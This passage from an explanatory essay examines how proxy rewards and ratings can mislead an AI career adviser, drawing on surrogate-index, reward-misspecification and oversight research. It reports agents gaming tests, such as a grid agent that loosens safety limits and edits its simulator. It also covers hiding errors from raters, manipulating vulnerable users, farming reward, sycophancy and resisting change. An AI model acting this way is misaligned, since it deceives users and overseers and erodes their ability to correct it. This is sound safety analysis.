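| Trace | Only across many users, and only if the company knows their groups | Yes, especially results from people the adviser would normally discourage |
| In time | At once for differences in advice, but years for effects on careers | Partly, since early results may not match later ones |
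| Attributable | Yes for advice, by changing only the name. On average for careers, in an experiment | Yes, if it comes from experiments |
| Agreed meaning | No, since people disagree about which rates should be equal | No, though better predictions could make the conflict smaller |
| Accurate once rewarded | Not for any single rate | Only if the company also checks what the reward leaves out |

Better predictions reduce the conflict between fairness measures because there are fewer errors to distribute. Some conflict will remain as long as careers depend partly on things no one can predict, such as whether a nurse will develop back problems. The company therefore has to choose which differences to accept, and its users may reasonably object to its choice.

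Rewarding an adviser for equalising a single rate creates another problem, because the adviser can do it by treating one group worse. In the nursing example, the false positive rates were 20 percent for younger users and 5 percent for older ones. The adviser could close that gap by encouraging 120 more older users who have no prospect of qualifying. Both rates would then be 20 percent, but no younger user would be better off.

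## Outcomes that arrive late or never

A company can check in an afternoon whether its AI career adviser treats older and younger users alike, but it takes years to find out how those users' careers went. Suppose the adviser wrongly recommends a nursing course to 20,000 users a year, and the harm appears only in how satisfied they are five years later. By the time the first results arrive, 100,000 people have received the bad advice. The company can still correct the adviser, because new users keep facing the same decision and new results keep coming in.

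Some outcomes happen only once. If AI advisers steered a tenth of a country's office workers into nursing, wages, hospitals and colleges would change. People could see the results, but they could not rerun the decade with different advice, and the same decision might never come up again.

Other outcomes arrive after everyone who could correct the agent is gone. The bookkeeper's great-grandchildren may be better or worse off because she retrained, but by then she will probably be dead and the company gone. A disaster that killed an agent's developers, or left them unable to change it, would end correction much sooner.

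### How much a late outcome counts

An agent that maximises discounted reward gives a reward *t* steps away a weight of γ^*t*, where γ is the discount factor. With daily steps, two factors that look almost identical produce very different weights:

| Delay | Weight at γ = 0.99 | Weight at γ = 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.6% | 96% |
| 10 years | About one part in ten thousand trillion | 69% |
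| 50 years | Effectively zero | 16% |
| 100 years | Effectively zero | 2.6% |

With a discount factor of 0.99 per day, a good career ten years from now would have to bring nearly ten thousand trillion times as much reward as a thumbs up today to count equally. An adviser trained this way would sacrifice almost no immediate reward to improve the bookkeeper's forties. The effect depends on the length of a step. If the adviser acted once a year, a reward ten years away would keep 90 percent of its weight at the same discount factor.

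A higher discount factor (γ) makes learning harder, because the total then includes thousands of days of unrelated variation in reward. If each day's reward varies independently by the same amount, the standard deviation of the discounted total is 1/√(1 − γ²) times that of a single day, or about 7 times at γ = 0.99 and 71 times at γ = 0.9999. Detecting a one-off benefit of a given size would therefore take about a hundred times as many users at 0.9999 as at 0.99.

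Developers choose a discount factor partly to make training manageable, so it may not reflect anyone's view of how much the future matters. In his 2006 review of the economics of climate change, Nicholas Stern discounted future wellbeing by only 0.1 percent a year, to allow for the chance that humanity would not survive. At that rate, wellbeing a century away keeps about 90 percent of its weight.

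An agent with a high discount factor doesn't have to wait for every late reward before it learns. Many agents learn to predict their future reward from their current situation, and adjust when the prediction changes. If the bookkeeper passes her first nursing exam, the adviser might raise its estimate of how she will feel about nursing in five years. But it can learn to make that estimate only if somebody has followed earlier students for five years.

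### The surrogate index

Doctors often use an early measurement, called a surrogate, in place of a later outcome, such as tumour size in place of survival. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) combines several early measurements to predict the later outcome. The method uses an experiment that has recorded only early results and a historical record of people's early and late results. The historical record need not include which treatment people received.

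The career company could apply it as follows:

1. It takes records of past users and fits a formula that predicts satisfaction after five years from early results, such as whether they found a job, and from what it knew about them at the start.
2. It randomly assigns new users to the old adviser or a new one, waits six months, and puts each user's early results into the formula. Each prediction is that user's surrogate index.
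3. It subtracts the average index among users of the old adviser from the average among users of the new one. The difference is the estimated effect on satisfaction after five years.

If the formula is linear, the last step amounts to multiplying the new adviser's effect on each early result by that result's weight in the formula and adding up the products.

The method needs random assignment, or something close enough to it, and two further assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that among users with the same early results and the same starting characteristics, knowing which adviser they had would not help predict their later satisfaction. In other words, the advice affects later satisfaction only through the early results, and no hidden factor influences both those results and later satisfaction. *Comparability* means that early results predict later satisfaction in the same way for past and present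 users. It would fail if past users had found their jobs during a boom in which employers treated staff unusually well.

Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job training programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California, which urged people to take any job they could find. Over nine years, the programme raised the average share of people in work by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers hid the later results, fitted their formula to records from three other places in California, and tried to predict that figure:

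| Quarters of results used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's effect was large at first and then shrank, so assuming the early effect would last gave an estimate almost twice the true effect. The index accounted for the decline, and after a year and a half its estimate was close to the true effect.

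But an official at the time would not have known that six quarters of data were enough and three were not. With six quarters, the researchers found no sign that surrogacy had failed. They did reject comparability, although the discrepancy was only about 1 point. They could test both assumptions because they had the later results; the two datasets the method normally uses aren't enough to test either. Without assuming surrogacy, the same six quarters were compatible with anything from a loss of 18.6 points to a gain of 12.4. Athey and colleagues therefore want researchers to build a library of indices that have worked in earlier programmes of the same kind.

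### When more jobs mean less satisfaction

Suppose the new adviser raises the share of users who find a job from 50 to 60 percent. In the company's records, people who found jobs were 0.8 points more satisfied with their lives after five years, on a scale from 0 to 10, than people who did not. The index predicts an average gain of

0.10 × 0.8 = 0.08 points.

But the new adviser gets some of its results by pushing people into jobs that don't suit them. If one user in ten ends up in a bad match and loses 2 points as a result, the average cost is 0.2 points. The true effect is

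0.08 − 0.20 = −0.12 points.

Surrogacy fails here because the early record looks the same for a good match and a bad one. Testing the adviser on a million users would only make the company more certain of the wrong figure. Hung and Chen (2026) explain in *The Proximal Surrogate Index* that an effect that bypasses the surrogates cannot be estimated from data of this kind, because neither dataset records both the treatment and the long-term outcome.

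In the *surrogate paradox*, a treatment improves a surrogate but harms the outcome it stands for. According to *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026), this possibility is why surrogates remain controversial in medicine. A surrogate can also improve without any clear benefit to patients. *Causal Effect Estimation Under Uncertain Statistical Surrogacy* (Liu, Levis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug. It won accelerated approval because it reduced plaque in the brain, although two large trials disagreed about whether it helped patients.

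The 0.8-point gap could mislead the company even if there were no bad matches. Healthy people may find work more easily and also be happier whether or not they work. If health accounts for 0.5 points of the gap, finding a job adds only 0.3, and the gain falls from 0.08 to 0.03. Hung and Chen correct for hidden factors like this by using other measurements that partly reflect them, such as test scores from before a training course. Their method still assumes that the treatment affects the outcome only through the surrogates.

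The company could reduce the error by also asking users after three months whether the job suited them. The index would then reflect much of the harm from bad matches. Athey and colleagues make the same point about advertising. An index based only on clicks would favour clickbait, but adding the time people spend on the website would probably expose it, because readers who feel tricked soon leave.

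It could also follow some users for the full five years. Liu and colleagues propose a method for experiments in which researchers eventually see the long-term outcome for at least some people. The method starts with an estimate that doesn't assume surrogacy, and uses surrogates only when doing so appears to reduce the overall error.

### How surrogates perform in practice

*Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) is the widest test over long periods of whether early results can predict later ones. It covers nine randomised trials in poorer countries, of treatments such as cash grants, psychotherapy and deworming, with outcomes recorded 5 to 20 years later. For each trial, it predicts the late results using only earlier surveys. The true effects averaged about 0.105 standard deviations, and the predictions were typically too low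 by 0.05 to 0.06, so they captured only about half the benefit.

Bernard and colleagues suggest that the surveys missed some of the ways the treatments helped, and that researchers could treat the index as a reasonable lower limit on a benefit. But the estimates tended to be too close to zero, so an index might make a harmful adviser look nearly harmless.

Technology companies have tested the method on many more experiments, over much shorter periods. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) covers 200 tests of Netflix's personalisation algorithms, which compared 1,098 new versions with the existing ones. It used the first 14 days of data to predict each version's effect over 63 days, and reports that the prediction led to the same statistical conclusion as the full results about 95 percent of the time.

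Agreement was easy to achieve because about 79 percent of versions had no significant effect over the full period, so an index that never showed an effect would have agreed that often. The reported figures are also slightly inconsistent. The index showed no significant effect in about 86.5 percent of cases, 7.5 points more than the full results, so the two could have agreed at most about 92.5 percent of the time.

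Two other figures are better measures of the index's value. Of the versions the index would have launched, 79 percent had a significant benefit over 63 days, and these made up 65 percent of all the versions with such a benefit. The index never recommended a version that was significantly harmful. Zhang and colleagues argue that missing a third of the improvements is acceptable, because a company that tests for two weeks instead of nine can run many more tests.

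The Netflix outcome was a daily average over all 63 days, so the first 14 days, which were used to predict it, were also 22 percent of the days being averaged. The forecast also covered a period only 4.5 times as long as the data. Fifty years is about 290 times as long as 63 days, and in that time a user may change jobs, move, have children or fall ill.

Other companies report similar experiences. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that an effect rarely changes from good to bad over time, though its size often changes. The exceptions tend to involve the quality of content, prices, and games that pressure players to spend money.

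For a random group of users, Facebook removed some of the checks that kept low-quality posts, such as clickbait, out of their feeds. After a month, these users were more active than other users by most measures, but after two years they were less active. A company that had tested the change for only a month would have thought it was an improvement.

Career advice may be more like these exceptions than like an ordinary website change, because its quality often becomes clear only after people have acted on it. Sigerson and colleagues also warn that evidence on how effects develop is scarce and unrepresentative. Companies usually stop a test early if the results are obviously bad, so they have fewer long records of harm than of benefit.

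Surrogacy also fails when a change is permanent. If the adviser keeps talking to the bookkeeper for five years, results from month six can't reflect what it says in year three. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (Hartog, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reports that both surrogacy and comparability failed in 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash. The paper's alternative method learns from completed experiments instead of from individual people. It finds past experiments whose early effects resembled those of the new one, and predicts that the new effect will develop in the same way. DoorDash could use this to forecast effects on day 55 from the first 20 days. To use this method, the career company would first need dozens of experiments that had each run for years.

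Using an index to train an adviser is harder than using it to judge one. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) used a surrogate index to choose which customers to target, aiming to raise revenue over 18 months. Choosing customers to maximise revenue in the first six months did not detectably beat the company's existing practice, so the index was a better target than the raw early results. But an agent may find ways to raise early results that nobody had tried when the historical data were collected. A participant in Sigerson's workshop gave the example of a company that learns people active on day 7 tend to stay, and then sends everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise, but it would no longer indicate as reliably that people will stay.

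Sigerson and colleagues conclude that "there is simply no substitute for a well-run long-term experiment". When the true outcome arrives, a company has to decide how much weight to give it relative to the proxy. *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star* (Chou, 2026) shows that in experiments at Netflix, the best weight on the true outcome rises with the number of users, because the noise in the true outcome that made the proxy useful averages out.

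### Flourishing over a lifetime and beyond

Studies that follow the same people for decades come closest to recording how whole lives go. One British study began with 5,362 people born in a single week of March 1946, and its members are now 80. More recently, the Global Flourishing Study has begun annual surveys of about 200,000 people in 22 countries, asking about their happiness, health, sense of purpose, character, relationships and finances.

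Such studies can show which early circumstances tend to precede a good old age, and they could provide the historical data for a surrogate index. But nobody randomly assigned the people born in 1946 to careers, so those who became nurses may have differed from those who became bookkeepers in ways that also affected how their lives went. This generation also started work before offices had computers, and comparability would require early results to predict later ones in the same way for someone starting work today.

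Randomised trials can last for decades too. The longest in Bernard and colleagues' collection followed people for 20 years after a deworming programme in Kenya. If a similar trial of career advice began today, its results would arrive in the 2040s and would describe an adviser from 2026.

Even the longest study covers only the people in it, but a society's flourishing also depends on effects that pass from one generation to the next. The philosopher Hilary Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that people often cannot tell whether such effects make an action better or worse overall.

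Helping an elderly person across the road slightly delays everyone nearby, which may change who meets whom and which children are eventually born. One of those children might become a tyrant, but so might a child who would have been born if nobody had helped. Greaves argues that in cases like this, there is no more reason to expect a tyrant from helping than from not helping, so these possibilities cancel out and people can reasonably ignore them.

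Greaves uses the term "complex cluelessness" for cases where we have reasons to expect both large good effects and large bad ones, and no clear way to weigh them. Sending thousands more people into nursing might keep patients alive longer and make a country richer. It might also delay better ways of providing care or draw nurses away from poorer countries, and each of these effects would have further effects.

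A small calculation shows why this matters. Suppose the advice does 1 unit of good in the near term, and its long-run effects are worth either +100 or −100. If *p* is the probability that they are good, the expected value is

1 + 100*p* − 100(1 − *p*) = 200*p* − 99.

The expected value is 1 if *p* is 0.50 and −1 if *p* is 0.49. If the evidence supports any value of *p* from 0.45 to 0.55, the expected value could be anywhere from −9 to 11, and the near-term benefit hardly affects the answer.

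One reply is that a rational person should settle on a single probability, however uncertain she feels, and act on it. That always gives an answer, but in this example changing the probability by one percentage point would reverse the answer, and nobody could justify choosing one value over the other.

Another reply is that most effects fade. If unrelated events have a 2 percent chance each year of wiping out the difference the advice made, only 13 percent of the expected effect remains after a century. The expected effects over all future time then add up to at most 50 years of the full effect. This limits the problem, but 50 years of uncertain effects could still outweigh a benefit that lasts five.

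Greaves has also argued, with William MacAskill, that people can predict the long-run effects of some actions, such as reducing the risk of human extinction, well enough to act on them. This may help a government or a charity choose its priorities, but it is little help to a bookkeeper deciding whether to become a nurse. Under a proposal called bracketing, people would instead set aside the consequences they are clueless about and decide based on the rest. The career company does this in practice whenever it judges its adviser only by what happens to users.

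These replies are about what to do without feedback, and none provides any. Two agents with different views about *p* could give advice for decades without getting feedback on which view was closer to the truth.

### Mistakes that end the experiment

An agent can learn from an irreversible outcome if it happens to many people separately. A user who sells her house to pay for a course may never get the house back, but her experience can improve the advice the next user receives. Hospitals learn from deaths in the same way. Trial and error fails when a mistake leaves nobody to try again, or when no similar situation will occur.

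Suppose an agent must open one of two doors and can't tell them apart. Behind one, everything goes well from then on. Behind the other, everything goes badly and there is no way back. If the agent opens the left door with probability *q*, its chance of disaster is *q* if the left door is the bad one and 1 − *q* if the right one is. The lowest chance of disaster it can guarantee is one half. The agent learns which door is bad as soon as it opens one, but by then it is too late to use that knowledge.

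Proofs that a learning agent will eventually do well usually assume that it can recover from any mistake. In 2021, Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter showed that, without this assumption, an agent that is certain to end up behaving optimally in every environment of a very broad class has to keep trying things. Under an assumption about the environment it is actually in, such an agent will almost surely be destroyed or incapacitated.

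Until a disaster happens, every policy has the same record of zero disasters, so the agent has no difference in reward to learn from, like the programming model whose sixteen solutions all passed. A clean record is also weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. If the chance of disaster each year is *p*, the chance of *n* years without one is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which stays above 5 percent until *n* reaches about 3/*p*. To rule out a yearly risk of 1 percent at the usual standard of evidence, people would need about 300 years without a disaster. For a risk of 1 in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 years.

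Engineers often learn about rare disasters from smaller failures, as when airlines investigate near misses. A near miss is a surrogate that helps only if large failures develop from small ones in a known way. That condition would not hold if an agent hid its bad behaviour until nobody could stop it, as Byrnes fears. Simulated disasters can be repeated safely, but whoever builds the simulation has to know roughly what a real disaster would be like.

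Some decisions can be made less final. If the adviser suggested that the bookkeeper take an evening course and volunteer on a ward for a few weekends before resigning, she would learn something about nursing while she could still keep her job. The company would also get feedback within months.

### Late outcomes and the five tests

| Test | Satisfaction five years after a career change | The effect of AI advice on a whole labour market | The flourishing of later generations |
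|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | Yes, if the company stays in touch | Partly, in national statistics | None that reaches today's agent or its trainers |
| In time | Five years late, or months if a surrogate holds | Too late to change the original decision | No |
| Attributable | On average, in an experiment that lasts five years | Only roughly, by comparing regions or countries | No |
| Agreed meaning | Partly, since satisfaction is only one view of a good life | No, since some groups gain and others lose | No, since people also disagree about how to count those who would otherwise never have been born |
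| Accurate once rewarded | Doubtful for a surrogate, better for a survey that someone else runs | Partly, since an agent could improve the statistics and little else | Nobody could check |

The career company can do the most about the first column. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the 0.12-point loss from bad matches, it would need about 4,400 answers from users of each adviser. If a quarter of users still replied after five years, it would have to enrol about 17,500 users of each adviser, which together is just over a third of its 100,000 users.

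By the time the company had the five-year answers, it would have replaced both advisers several times. The experiment would still show whether job placement after six months had predicted satisfaction after five years. If it had not, the company would know to stop using placement to judge later advisers.

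## What happens to the outcomes a proxy leaves out

A company that stops judging its adviser by job placement still has to reward it for something, and anything the company can measure within a few months will leave out part of what users care about. A more effective adviser can make these omitted outcomes worse if they compete with the rewarded ones for a user's time or money.

### Easy and hard goals

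Paul Christiano (2019) argues in *What failure looks like* that machine learning widens the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. In his example, someone who wants a voter called Bob to vote for Alice can try many kinds of persuasion and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants can't use trial and error, because Bob's vote doesn't show whether he decided well. The helper has to understand the question and have reasons to think the help will lead to a good answer.

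Christiano gives five pairs of goals:

| Easier to measure | Harder to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping her find out what is true |
| Making her feel less uncertain | Increasing her knowledge of the world |
| Raising her reported life satisfaction | Helping her live a good life |
| Reducing reported crime | Preventing crime |
| Increasing her wealth on paper | Increasing her effective control over resources |

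People already find it easier to pursue goals that can be scored. Machine learning lets them test far more strategies than before, but only for those goals. An AI career adviser trained this way might become much more persuasive while its advice improves only slightly.

Christiano expects proxies to track the outcomes they stand for at first and later stop tracking them. Companies that pursue profit serve their customers until manipulating them becomes the easier way to make more money. Police forces reduce complaints by doing their job well, and later by discouraging people from complaining. At first, people notice such problems and improve the measures. As the systems become more complex, people need AI to improve the measures too, and they choose that AI by its measurable results. People may never all agree that something has gone wrong, particularly if they are getting richer.

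The essay describes failure without predicting it. In a comment on the essay, Christiano wrote that his median expectation was that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

### Objections from history

People have used powerful optimisation methods before and have usually noticed when the results were absurd. In the late 1940s, the mathematician George Dantzig invented the simplex algorithm, an efficient way to solve a large class of planning problems. He later used it on a computer to plan his own diet, and the first menu included 500 gallons of vinegar. He removed vinegar from the list of foods, and the next menu had 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts, he gave up and chose a sensible diet himself.

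Dantzig could see that the menu called for 500 gallons of vinegar before he ate anything. A career adviser's recommendations reach thousands of people before anyone knows how they will turn out, and bad ones can look reasonable. Nobody reading Joan's conversation would have found the two vacancies she was offered as odd as that menu.

Another objection is that tools built around crude measures often do a lot of good. Search engines optimise measurable quantities and have still given people much better access to information. Christiano accepts that people may benefit greatly from AI, but he worries that they may lose influence over the future to systems that pursue measurable goals more effectively than people can pursue their own.

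Some critics also doubt that an AI could carry out the schemes Christiano describes and still have only crude goals. They argue that hiding police failures from every survey and journalist would take a broad understanding of the world. They add that developers might teach a system with that understanding to follow vague instructions on quick tasks, and it might then follow them on slow ones too. Christiano replies that developers still choose between systems by trial and error, so they can select only for what they can score. A system trained to earn thanks this week might learn to care about users' lives, or to earn as much thanks as possible over many years. He considers it an open empirical question how training will carry over.

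*Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020) gives several reasons why people might keep using systems that harm them. A company that gives up a profitable system may lose ground to competitors, and those who profit from such systems can lobby against regulation. The harm may be hard to demonstrate when every measured quantity is improving. People may also lose the skills they need to manage without the systems, and the systems may eventually resist being changed.

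Clarke's historical examples suggest that some proxies do more harm than others. CompStat, a system that US police departments use to track crime, influenced officers' pay and promotion. In one year, reported crime in New York was down 80 percent, but officers said in interviews that the true fall was about 40 percent. Clarke thinks the pressure to improve the crime figures may have made cities less safe than they would otherwise have been. Academics face similar pressure to publish, which distorts some of their research, but Clarke thinks the system may still do more good than harm and sees no clearly better replacement. These cases suggest that the damage depends partly on how easily people can improve a number without doing the job, and on whether anyone can catch them.

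### A theorem about omitted attributes

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a result about what a proxy leaves out. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so she can't have unlimited amounts of all of them. She gives a robot a proxy reward that depends on only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world until that reward is as high as possible.

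Suppose a career adviser's user has 10 units of time and energy to divide between earning money (*a*) and her family (*b*). The value of her life is √*a* + √*b*, so each additional unit of either adds less than the one before. The company rewards the adviser only for *a*.

| Money, *a* | Family, *b* | Adviser's reward | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
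| 9 | 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 3.16 |

Moving from 5 and 5 to 10 and 0 doubles the reward but cuts the value from 4.47 to 3.16. A user who starts at 1 and 9 benefits at first, and is no worse off at 9 and 1. Most of the harm comes from moving the last unit, from 9 and 1 to 10 and 0, which reduces the value by 0.84.

The paper's first theorem applies to any continuous reward that always rises with the attributes it includes. If the world settles into a final state under such a reward, every omitted attribute ends up at the lowest level it can reach. If one were any higher, the robot could reduce it further to increase a rewarded attribute. The harm is sometimes limited. In the example, family time can't fall below zero, so the value never falls below 3.16.

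The second theorem gives a condition under which the loss has no limit. For every level of value, the possible states of the world that are at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than that level. If the condition holds, fully optimising any incomplete reward will eventually bring the value down to any given level, as long as some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without the condition, there is no such guarantee.

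The square-root example can't show an unlimited loss because neither quantity can go below zero. Suppose instead that *b* is savings, which can turn into debt, and that the value is −2^(−*a*) − 2^(−*b*), with *a* and *b* still adding up to 10:

| *a* | *b* | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0 | −1.00 |
| 15 | −5 | −32 |
| 20 | −10 | −1,024 |

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also simulate a service that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the community's wellbeing, but they reward only two of the four. Total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. It eventually drops below its starting level, whichever two they reward.

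### How to avoid the loss

The result fails if one attribute can fully replace another. If the value of the user's life were *a* + *b*, changing *a* and *b* from 5 and 5 to 10 and 0 would leave it at 10. The second theorem's condition wouldn't hold, because *a* could rise forever while *b* fell by the same amount, and the total would stay the same. But few people would accept unlimited pay in place of all their time with their children.

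A robot can also avoid the loss by leaving omitted attributes alone. Suppose the user devotes 2 units to money and 5 to her family, and has 3 units to spare. If the adviser can use only the spare units, rewarding *a* raises the value from 3.65 to 4.47. But the adviser has to know which attributes to leave alone, and the company may not have thought of everything its users care about.

The other remedy is to keep changing the reward. When the user has 1 of money and 9 of family time, a little more money is worth three times as much to her as the same amount of family time, so the company should reward money. At 5 and 5 the two are worth the same, and the company should stop rewarding money. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeated small corrections of this kind improve matters, provided that the robot works slowly enough for people to react and doesn't waste what it takes from the omitted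 attributes. If it might waste what it takes, the only safe policy is to switch it off at once. The robot also must not interfere with people's ability to change its reward.

In the model, before choosing each new reward, the person sees the whole world, including the attributes that the old reward left out. The company sees much less. If it learns about a user's family life only after five years, it will correct its adviser using information that is five years old.

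### Very capable agents

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask when a wrong reward leads to disaster rather than just disappointing results. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. An agent with such a reward could find a cure for cancer that its designers would never have thought of, but it could also find harmful strategies that they didn't know to forbid.

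One argument compares a robot that has a random policy with a superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward. The first falls over and lies on the floor, which is useless but harmless. The second would rearrange the world to suit its reward, and people would probably not survive. The danger therefore comes from the robot's competence. In one example, an AI agent maintains the software for an electricity grid and earns reward for having few outages and passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so the software still passes. The grid is now at risk of a catastrophic blackout.

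Designers could add a rule against any one of these tricks, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many to list. They prove a lower limit on how much information about people's preferences a safe reward must contain:

bits needed ≥ (1/*p*) × [*v* log₂(*v*/*e*) + (1 − *v*) log₂((1 − *v*)/(1 − *e*))].

Here *v* is the lowest value that counts as safe, *e* is roughly the value an agent would produce by maximising a random reward, and *p* measures how likely it is that a capable agent can bring about any particular outcome.

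The limit can be small. If *v* is 0.5, *e* is 0.01 and *p* is one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, less than a typical phone photo. Marklund and colleagues expect much more extreme numbers. They suggest that describing a single outcome for a coding agent might take terabytes, and that designers might need to describe millions or billions of outcomes because most would be unattainable. How alarming the theorem is therefore depends on how rare safe outcomes are among the outcomes a powerful agent might pursue, and nobody has measured that rarity.

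The theorem also assumes that when an agent learns the value of one outcome, it learns nothing about the value of any other. A second version lets the agent generalise perfectly within groups of similar outcomes but not between groups. Marklund and colleagues argue that this would not help much, and they leave other kinds of generalisation to future work. People's preferences surely have more structure than either version allows, so a real agent might need much less information.

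### Rewarding the steps towards a goal

A reward can also go wrong by including something that people value only as a means to something else. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for a useful step can stop an agent from ever reaching the goal.

Their mathematical example has three states, which can represent stages of a career. In an ordinary week, the user has a settled job, which scores 0, and a good opening has a 1 percent chance of appearing. If one does, she spends the next week job-hunting, which she dislikes and which scores −1. The week after, she starts a better job, which scores 100, and then she is settled again. A full cycle takes 102 weeks on average and is worth 99 points, or about 0.97 points a week.

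Suppose the company scores a week of job-hunting as 1 instead of −1, because job-hunting leads to better jobs. A full cycle then earns the adviser 101 points, or 0.99 a week. But the adviser can earn 1 point a week by keeping the user job-hunting forever. Training would favour this policy, although its true value of −1 a week is the worst possible.

Human ratings can introduce the same error. Someone comparing two partly finished attempts will tend to prefer the one that looks more likely to succeed. Common methods of learning a reward assume that the person is judging only what has already happened, so they reward apparent promise as well as actual results. In a 2018 experiment with the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent trained on a learned reward climbed a ladder toward a key it needed, then stayed on the top rung indefinitely because it was getting reward for being close to the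 key.

Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. A human therapist might ask a patient to wait a minute before washing her hands, and then gradually lengthen the wait. An AI rewarded for each successful wait could keep the wait at one minute, because a cured patient would leave and provide no further reward.

The theorem covers only the three-state example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever an agent can repeat a step often and reach the goal only rarely. Career advice is one such case, because most people don't want a new job often. Researchers have known since 1999 how to reward progress without changing which policy is best. The agent gains points for moving closer to the goal and loses them for moving away, so it earns nothing extra by standing still. This method still requires a correct reward for the goal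 itself.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

Ratings are probably the most common proxy for whether an AI system has served people well. Raters often can't see everything the system did, especially when it works with files or websites in the background. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) analyses what training on such ratings would reward.

One of their examples is an agent that installs software and can hide its error messages. A career adviser could do something similar when it applies for a job through an unreliable website. Suppose the application succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 10 points to the user. When it fails, the employer receives a half-finished form. A failure is worth −5 if the adviser reports the error and −6 if the adviser hides it, because then the user can't fix the form.

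A user who hears nothing doesn't know whether the application failed or the adviser sensibly decided not to apply, which would be worth 0. If she thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden failure, she values silence at 0.1 × −6 = −0.6. The averages are:

| | True value | Value as the user sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Apply and report any error | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Apply and hide any error | 2.0 | 4.7 |

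Training on her ratings would therefore teach the adviser to hide errors. Honesty would score better only if she thought a hidden failure was more than five-sixths likely. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*, because the agent scores higher by making raters overestimate how well it did. This can happen without any intention to deceive.

Suspicious raters create a different problem, which Lang and colleagues call *overjustification*. The agent gives up real value so that raters won't underestimate it. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting going through last week's work and leaves no time to plan the next steps. If users suspected that a quiet adviser was doing nothing, the adviser could score higher by sending them long reports they didn't want to read.

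Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy with the best ratings is not truly the best, and the truly best policy doesn't get the best ratings, then the top-rated policy must show at least one of these two failures, deceptive inflation or overjustification, compared with the truly best one. They assume that what happened completely determines what the rater sees, and that she has a consistent belief about what lies behind it.

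### Working out what raters believed

A company that knew what its raters believed could interpret their ratings more accurately. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simple simulations. Ordinary training never found the best policy, while training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found it in three, once by luck. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same to the rater whether or not the agent had been ready to hide errors, so her ratings couldn't show how much she would mind if it had been.

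In practice, nobody can write down a rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose modelling her beliefs about a smaller number of features she cares about. When raters praised the robot claw that only appeared to hold a ball, they believed it was holding the ball. With this information, a system could infer that they valued grasping and reward the robot for actually grasping the ball.

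Similarly, Joan thanked the adviser because she believed it had told her about every suitable job. If the company knew this was her reason, it could treat her thanks as evidence that she values a complete list, and stop rewarding the adviser for giving her an incomplete one.

Lang and Forré prove that a person's ratings can fully reveal her values if her beliefs about the cases she rates vary enough to separate the features. The company's model of those beliefs doesn't have to be exact, as long as it is flexible enough to represent her actual beliefs. They make a preliminary proposal to build this model by adapting large AI models.

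Even a perfect model of Joan's beliefs would show only what she wants. The company would still need to know whether the adviser had given her that. The company can check its own records for hidden vacancies, but those records can't show whether she will be happy with her choice in ten years.

### Training on approval

Several experiments have found that training on approval can teach models to mislead. In one that Lang and Forré describe, a language model edited a file to convince a simulated evaluator that it had completed a checklist. In another, from 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues had people judge a model's answers under a time limit. After training on human approval, the model was no better at the tasks, but people accepted its wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points for questions about a long passage and 18 for programming problems.

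Training a model on user ratings can also harm only some of its users. In 2024, Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and four co-authors trained language models on feedback from simulated users, some of whom were easy to manipulate. Even when only 2 percent of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well towards everyone else. A company that checked a random sample of conversations could easily have missed this. Adding safety training or using another model to filter out harmful examples sometimes helped, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

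In a live test with real users, training Meta's assistant to earn "love" reactions increased them by 28 percent. The assistant also became more likely to say goodbye and send its love, which the researchers reported as reward hacking.

The best-known case is an update that OpenAI released in April 2025 to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they said. OpenAI later acknowledged that the update also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing it on 28 April, three days after completing its release.

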